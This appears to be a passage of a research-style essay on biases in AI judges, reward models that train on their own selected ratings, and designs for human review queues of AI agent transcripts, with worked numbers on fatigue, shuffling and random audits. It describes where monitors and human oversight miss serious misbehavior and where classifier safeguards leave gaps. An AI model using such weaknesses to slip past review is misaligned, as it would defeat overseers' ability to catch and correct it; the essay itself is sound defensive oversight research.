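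Combining the rankings from three shuffles raised τ to between 0.72 and 0.80. Picking one item at a time and reshuffling the rest raised it to between 0.76 and 0.83, but needed 25 runs of the model instead of one. Another method gave each input position a more equal chance of reaching the top five, but its rankings barely agreed with one another (τ below 0.13). A developer who checks only average exposure could therefore miss this instability.

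### What scoring both orders leaves unsolved

The standard remedy for pairs is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and count a disagreement as a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this removes systematic position bias but doubles the cost. At the flip rates Zarei and colleagues measured, it would also turn between a quarter and a half of pairs into ties.

They also let the judges answer "Equal" and had them analyze each summary in writing before comparing the two. When judges compared the summaries on four separate criteria, both changes together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, mostly because they answered "Equal" both times. The study included no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would also consider those summaries equal.

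A judge can also be perfectly consistent and still prefer the wrong answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, explain why swapping answers can't reveal a preference for elaborate writing. In their model, the probability that the judge picks the first answer, A, over B depends on

(*q*_A − *q*_B) + *c*(*x*_A − *x*_B) + κ

where *q* is quality, *x* is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, *c* is the judge's taste for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the first position. Swapping the answers reverses the first two terms but leaves κ unchanged, so comparisons in both orders reveal κ.

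The comparisons can't separate an answer's quality, *q*, from the judge's taste for its style, *c*. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a plain one by a total of 1. It may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and the judge may favor elaboration by 1. Every comparison would come out the same way under either explanation, so collecting 26 times as many added no information about which was right.

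Statistical corrections for a judge's preference for elaborate answers usually assume that such answers are no better on average. On questions that researchers designed to make this assumption true, the correction helped five inexpensive judges find more of the five best answers out of 30. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, went from finding 50% of the best answers to finding 82%. The strongest judges gained nothing, and on two other datasets the correction made results worse. Showing a judge the same content in plain and elaborate versions reveals whether it favors elaboration. A small set of trusted labels can show whether the correction helps.

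Human comparisons can correct other differences between a judge's preferences and people's. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines a limited number of human comparisons with more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, collected with each pair shown in both orders. A developer who ranks 20 models from *n* human comparisons alone has to estimate 19 independent differences between them, and the expected error is roughly 19/(2*n*). If the developer instead uses human comparisons only to scale the judges' shared scores, the error is about Δ + 1/(2*n*), where Δ is how far the judges' shared preferences differ from people's.

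With 800 human comparisons, using the judges' scores is better if Δ is below about 0.011. More comparisons reduce the other terms but not Δ, so the method can give human evidence more weight when the judges are unreliable. This works only if the human comparisons include cases that reveal the difference.

### When selected ratings train the selector

If the selecting AI also learns from the ratings it collects, its undetected errors can persist. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores a confidently worded false answer above a hesitant true one in 100 of 1,000 pairs, with 95% confidence each time. A system that sends people only the pairs where the model's confidence is below 70% will send none of these 100. The AI labels them itself, and the next reward model learns from 100 wrong labels. The new model may make the same errors with even higher confidence, so the system becomes less likely to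 send such pairs to people in the next round.

Choosing candidate answers by score can hide the same mistake. If the reward model gives elaborate answers higher scores and raters see only the top two, both will usually be elaborate. When both are elaborate, *x*_A − *x*_B in the formula above is 0, so the raters' choices contain no information about whether people like elaboration. Raters may judge every such pair correctly without correcting how the reward model scores elaboration. Reweighting the ratings can't supply the missing comparisons between elaborate and plain answers, just as it can't supply ratings for products that a recommender never shows.

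Training a judge to be more consistent doesn't fix this either. Some developers reward judges for being correct and for giving the same verdict regardless of the order in which the two answers appear. But a judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would earn the full reward for consistency. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a more promising approach, because it also searches for pairs that resemble the reward model's known errors. However, people have to label an example of an error before the system can search for others like it.

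As in document review, a random sample can find unfamiliar errors. A 5% sample of the pairs the AI was confident about would include about five of the 100 bad ones. The developer should also draw some candidate answers at random, because sampling only from the pairs the AI selected would omit the answers it rejected.

The people who check this sample may need more skill than ordinary raters. In the fact-checking study, a 5% sample of the AI's confident ratings would contain 82 sentences. The AI would misjudge roughly six of them, but a majority vote of unassisted raters would misjudge 15. Training on those votes would add more errors than it removed, so the developer would do better to give the sample to the careful raters who produced the reference labels.

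## One review queue worked through under different designs

Reviewers miss some of the harmful transcripts they read, and the best queue design depends on when and why. Most of the calculations for monitoring queues so far assume that they miss none. In this invented example, a team receives 10,000 transcripts a day, 20 of which show serious misbehavior, and has time to read 200. Its monitor ranks 15 of the 20 in the top 200, with 12 in the first hundred and three in the second. The other five are among the 9,800 that nobody reads.

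### Fatigue and distrust

If reviewers recognize 90% of the serious transcripts they read, they find an average of 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 a day. If that rate stays constant, filtering the queue to 200 transcripts and reading the top 200 of a ranking give the same result, regardless of the order in which reviewers read them.

Suppose reviewers working in ranked order recognize 90% of the serious transcripts in the first hundred but only 60% in the second. They find 12 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 = 12.6 serious transcripts. Whether shuffling the batch would help depends on why their recognition rate falls.

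If reviewers get tired, they detect less in the second half of the session, whatever they are reading. Shuffling puts an average of 7.5 serious transcripts in each half, so reviewers see more of them when tired and find, on average, 7.5 × 0.9 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 11.25.

Detection falls if reviewers read the second hundred transcripts less carefully because they know the monitor scored them as less suspicious. Once the team shuffles the batch and hides the scores, reviewers can't tell which transcripts those are, and detection returns to 90%.

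| Detection | Ranked order | Shuffled, scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 90% | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Falls to 60% through fatigue | 12.6 | 11.25 |
| Falls to 60% through distrust of low ranks | 12.6 | 13.5 |

The two possible causes of the drop have opposite remedies. If both contribute and fatigue accounts for a share *f* of the 30-point drop, a shuffled batch yields 13.5 − 2.25*f*, which is more than the ranked order yields as long as *f* is below 40%.

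Shuffling reduces the number of serious transcripts caught under fatigue only because the monitor put four times as many of them in the first hundred as in the second. Its benefit under distrust depends on low-ranked transcripts being no harder to judge. If the monitor scored them lower because their evidence is subtle, reviewers may catch only 60% of the serious ones wherever they appear, and shuffling would not help.

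A break after the first hundred could help more than either order. If it fully restores tired reviewers' detection rate, they find 13.5 in any order, so a team that shuffles the batch and schedules a break is protected against both causes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotating people between tasks.

### How much reviewers tire

For some kinds of reading, a fall from 90% to 60% would be extreme. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed scans of more than a million women in England, read by 360 specialists, and found no significant fall in cancer detection over up to 200 consecutive scans. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further scans (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 scans, the lower limit compounds to 0.994²⁰, or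 about 0.89. The data are therefore compatible with a fall from 90% to about 80% between the first hundred scans and the second, but not with a fall to 60%.

The specialists did speed up, from 74 seconds per scan to 55, and called back 3.2% of women instead of 4.7%. The drop in callbacks came from fewer false alarms. They could also set their own pace and choose when to rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an airport study in which baggage screeners showed little decline under light and moderate workloads but a clearer one under a heavy load.

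People approving an AI agent's commands did much worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The prompts weren't ranked, so distrust of low ranks can't explain the decline. Tiredness or the habit of approving routine commands could explain it. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

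This kind of habit resembles the low-prevalence effect that Evans and colleagues found in radiologists, and it complicates the choice of order. In the ranked batch, 12% of the first hundred transcripts are serious and 3% of the second, while shuffling makes it 7.5% throughout. If detection rises linearly from 60% at a rate of 3% to 90% at 12%, reviewers would catch 75% of the serious transcripts in the shuffled batch, or 11.25, the same as under fatigue. If detection stays at 90% unless serious transcripts are rarer than 7.5%, they would find 13.5.

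The surrounding items can also have the opposite effect. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, placed the same documents in different review sets. People judged 54% of them relevant when the other documents were random or ones a classifier was unsure about, but only 42% when the others were likely to be relevant. A borderline transcript may likewise look harmless to someone who has just read ten flagrant ones.

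Shuffling seems to take little extra time. In *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022) had assessors label web pages for 160 search topics, in either ranked or random order. Each topic had about 200 pages, similar to the team's daily batch. The order made no substantial difference to the time spent on each page or to how well the assessors agreed, but ranked order made them favor pages that many search systems had placed high.

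### Finding out which cause applies

Reviewers' behavior doesn't reliably show the cause. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people working with AI agents adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. No single behavior consistently indicated good or bad oversight. Speeding up might suggest fatigue, but the breast-screening specialists sped up without a measurable loss of detection.

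Having two people read the batch in opposite directions would be more informative. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes an English trial that did this with mammograms, so that any late decline would affect different scans for each reader. In the monitoring queue, one reviewer could start at rank 1 and the other at rank 200, and both would see the ranks. If fatigue is the cause, the reviewer who starts at rank 200 will catch 90% of the serious low-ranked transcripts and 60% of the high-ranked ones. If distrust is the cause, both reviewers will catch only 60% of the low-ranked ones.

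The team can't count the transcripts that both reviewers miss, so it would have to plant some known ones, as Evans and colleagues suggest for routine audits of screening. With about 32 planted low-ranked transcripts per reviewer, spread over several weeks, a real difference between 90% and 60% would be statistically significant about four times in five.

Reversing the order is a less useful remedy. It had no effect on results in the English trial. Assuming their misses are independent, two tired reviewers in the example would together find an average of 14.4 of the 15 serious transcripts whether they read the ranked batch in the same order or in opposite orders. If the batch were shuffled, reading it in opposite orders would raise the average from 13.7 to 14.4.

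### Busy days and quiet days

The time available also changes from day to day. The next table assumes that detection stays at 90% and that two of the five remaining serious transcripts rank between 201 and 400.

| Transcripts read | Ranking | Filter to a shuffled 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.8 | 6.75 |
| 200 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 400 | 15.3 | 13.5 |

On a quiet day with time for 400 transcripts, a reviewer with a ranking can continue past rank 200, while one with a filter runs out of flagged transcripts. The gain of 1.8 transcripts depends on the monitor's scores remaining informative below the cutoff. If the five remaining transcripts were scattered at random among the 9,800, another 200 reads would find about 0.1 of them on average.

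On a busy day, a reviewer who has to stop halfway through the shuffled set will have seen, on average, only half of its serious transcripts. If the team had known in advance that time would be short, it could have moved the cutoff to 100 transcripts and shuffled those, and the reviewer would have found 10.8 serious ones. A shuffled filter works best when the team can predict how many transcripts it will be able to review.

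If reviewers tire quickly, using the extra time on a quiet day to review a larger shuffled batch could make them find fewer serious transcripts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is fully reliable up to some number of items, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further item until only 20% is left. If the decline starts after 100 items, the reviewer finds about 10.2 serious transcripts in a shuffled batch of 200 but only 7.5 in a shuffled batch of 400, because three quarters of them now come up after the decline begins. In ranked order, the reviewer finds 13.1 and 13.5, since the added transcripts come last, after the reviewer has already seen the important ones. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people.

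### Reserving places for random transcripts

In the designs so far, nobody checks the transcripts left unread on a normal day. Suppose the team now reads the top 180 and uses the other 20 reads for transcripts drawn at random from the remaining 9,820. If the three serious transcripts in ranks 101 to 200 are spread evenly, ranks 181 to 200 contain an average of 0.6. By not reading those ranks, the team finds 0.54 fewer serious transcripts a day, and through the random reads it finds one it would have missed about once every hundred days.

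After 50 days, the team has a random sample of 1,000 transcripts and has forgone about 27 serious ones. There is a 60% chance that the team has found no misses in the sample. In that case, the 3/*n* bound from document review, adjusted for 90% detection, allows up to about 33 misses a day, although the true number is between five and six.

That is a poor estimate of how well a working monitor performs, but the sample is better at revealing a breakdown. If a new kind of misbehavior left 100 serious transcripts a day below the cutoff, 20 random reads a day would have an 84% chance of finding at least one within ten days. Pooling the days assumes that the miss rate stays roughly constant. How much the sampling sacrifices depends on how many serious transcripts are just above the cutoff.

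The random transcripts should look like the rest of the batch. If they come at the end of a ranked list or carry a label, reviewers may distrust them too. If reviewers detected 60% of the problems they read, finding none in a sample of 1,000 would be consistent with up to 49 misses a day.

The IRS, the US tax authority, runs a similar system on a large scale. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency audits tax returns that look likely to be wrong and, separately, about 15,000 a year drawn at random within groups of taxpayers. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train its risk model. In simulations on past audits, choosing only the returns with the highest predicted errors gave substantially biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding even a small amount of random selection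 greatly reduced the bias.

As a compromise, they also propose auditing the riskiest returns and filling the remaining places by a lottery that favors riskier ones. Since each return's odds are known, weighting can correct the estimate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends a similar lottery for insurance claims, because insurers that investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud.

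*Shuffling a Stacked Deck* recommends that search engines give about one place in ten to pages that no users have discovered yet, and expects that most users wouldn't notice. The team's 20 reads in 200 are the same share.

### Keeping the removed items within reach

A team can also combine features of ranking and filtering. The table compares three such designs on the four tests of preserved judgment.

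| Design | Reach | Attention | Ownership | Discovery of the monitor's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled set of 200 with a link to the rest | All 10,000 | Even across the 200 | Strong if scores stay hidden until the verdict | Only if someone opens the rest |
| Ranking with 20 random places | All 10,000 | The top 180 and 20 others | Weaker, because the order reveals the monitor's opinion | Slow, but doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious |
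| Filter that logs and displays removals | Everything in the log | Mostly the 200 | Depends on how the 200 appear | When someone has a reason to search the log |

The ownership entries are based on the experiments in which people judged items before seeing the AI's verdict or in shuffled order. All three designs meet the reach criterion, but the first and third do so only if someone chooses to look at the items the monitor set aside.

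Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, uses a link of this kind, though it doesn't shuffle. It shows up to five comments under each answer and puts the rest behind the link. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*, counted 4.4 million hidden comments and found them as informative as the visible ones. The site sorts comments by votes, but 87% have none, so age usually determines which ones it hides. A monitor that gives many transcripts the same score would make the team's cutoff similarly arbitrary.

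In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts containing coronavirus misinformation. According to The Week's *Facebook put coronavirus misinformation warnings on about 40 million posts in March*, the company said that people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post 95% of the time. By contrast, more than 90% of respondents to a survey in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* said they would be likely to click on a censored post.

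The survey measured intentions, and the two kinds of content differ, so neither figure predicts what a professional reviewer would do. Facebook's warnings also gave people a reason not to open the posts, which a link to the rest of the queue does not. But a reviewer who has just used all the budgeted time on 200 transcripts has none left to follow the link.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that actions the classifier blocks in Claude Code's auto mode appear under a "Recently denied" tab, where the user can retry them with manual approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The tab omits actions that Claude Code denies because the classifier failed to return a verdict. As with OpenAI's Auto-review, the user also never sees the dangerous actions that the AI wrongly approved. In the monitoring queue, the equivalent mistakes are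 among the 9,800 transcripts below the cutoff, so the team needs to log those transcripts.

If the team keeps full transcripts, it can also search them again later with a different monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading the 30 tested whether red teaming adequately explained the flags, but it couldn't show what Sonnet 5 had missed.
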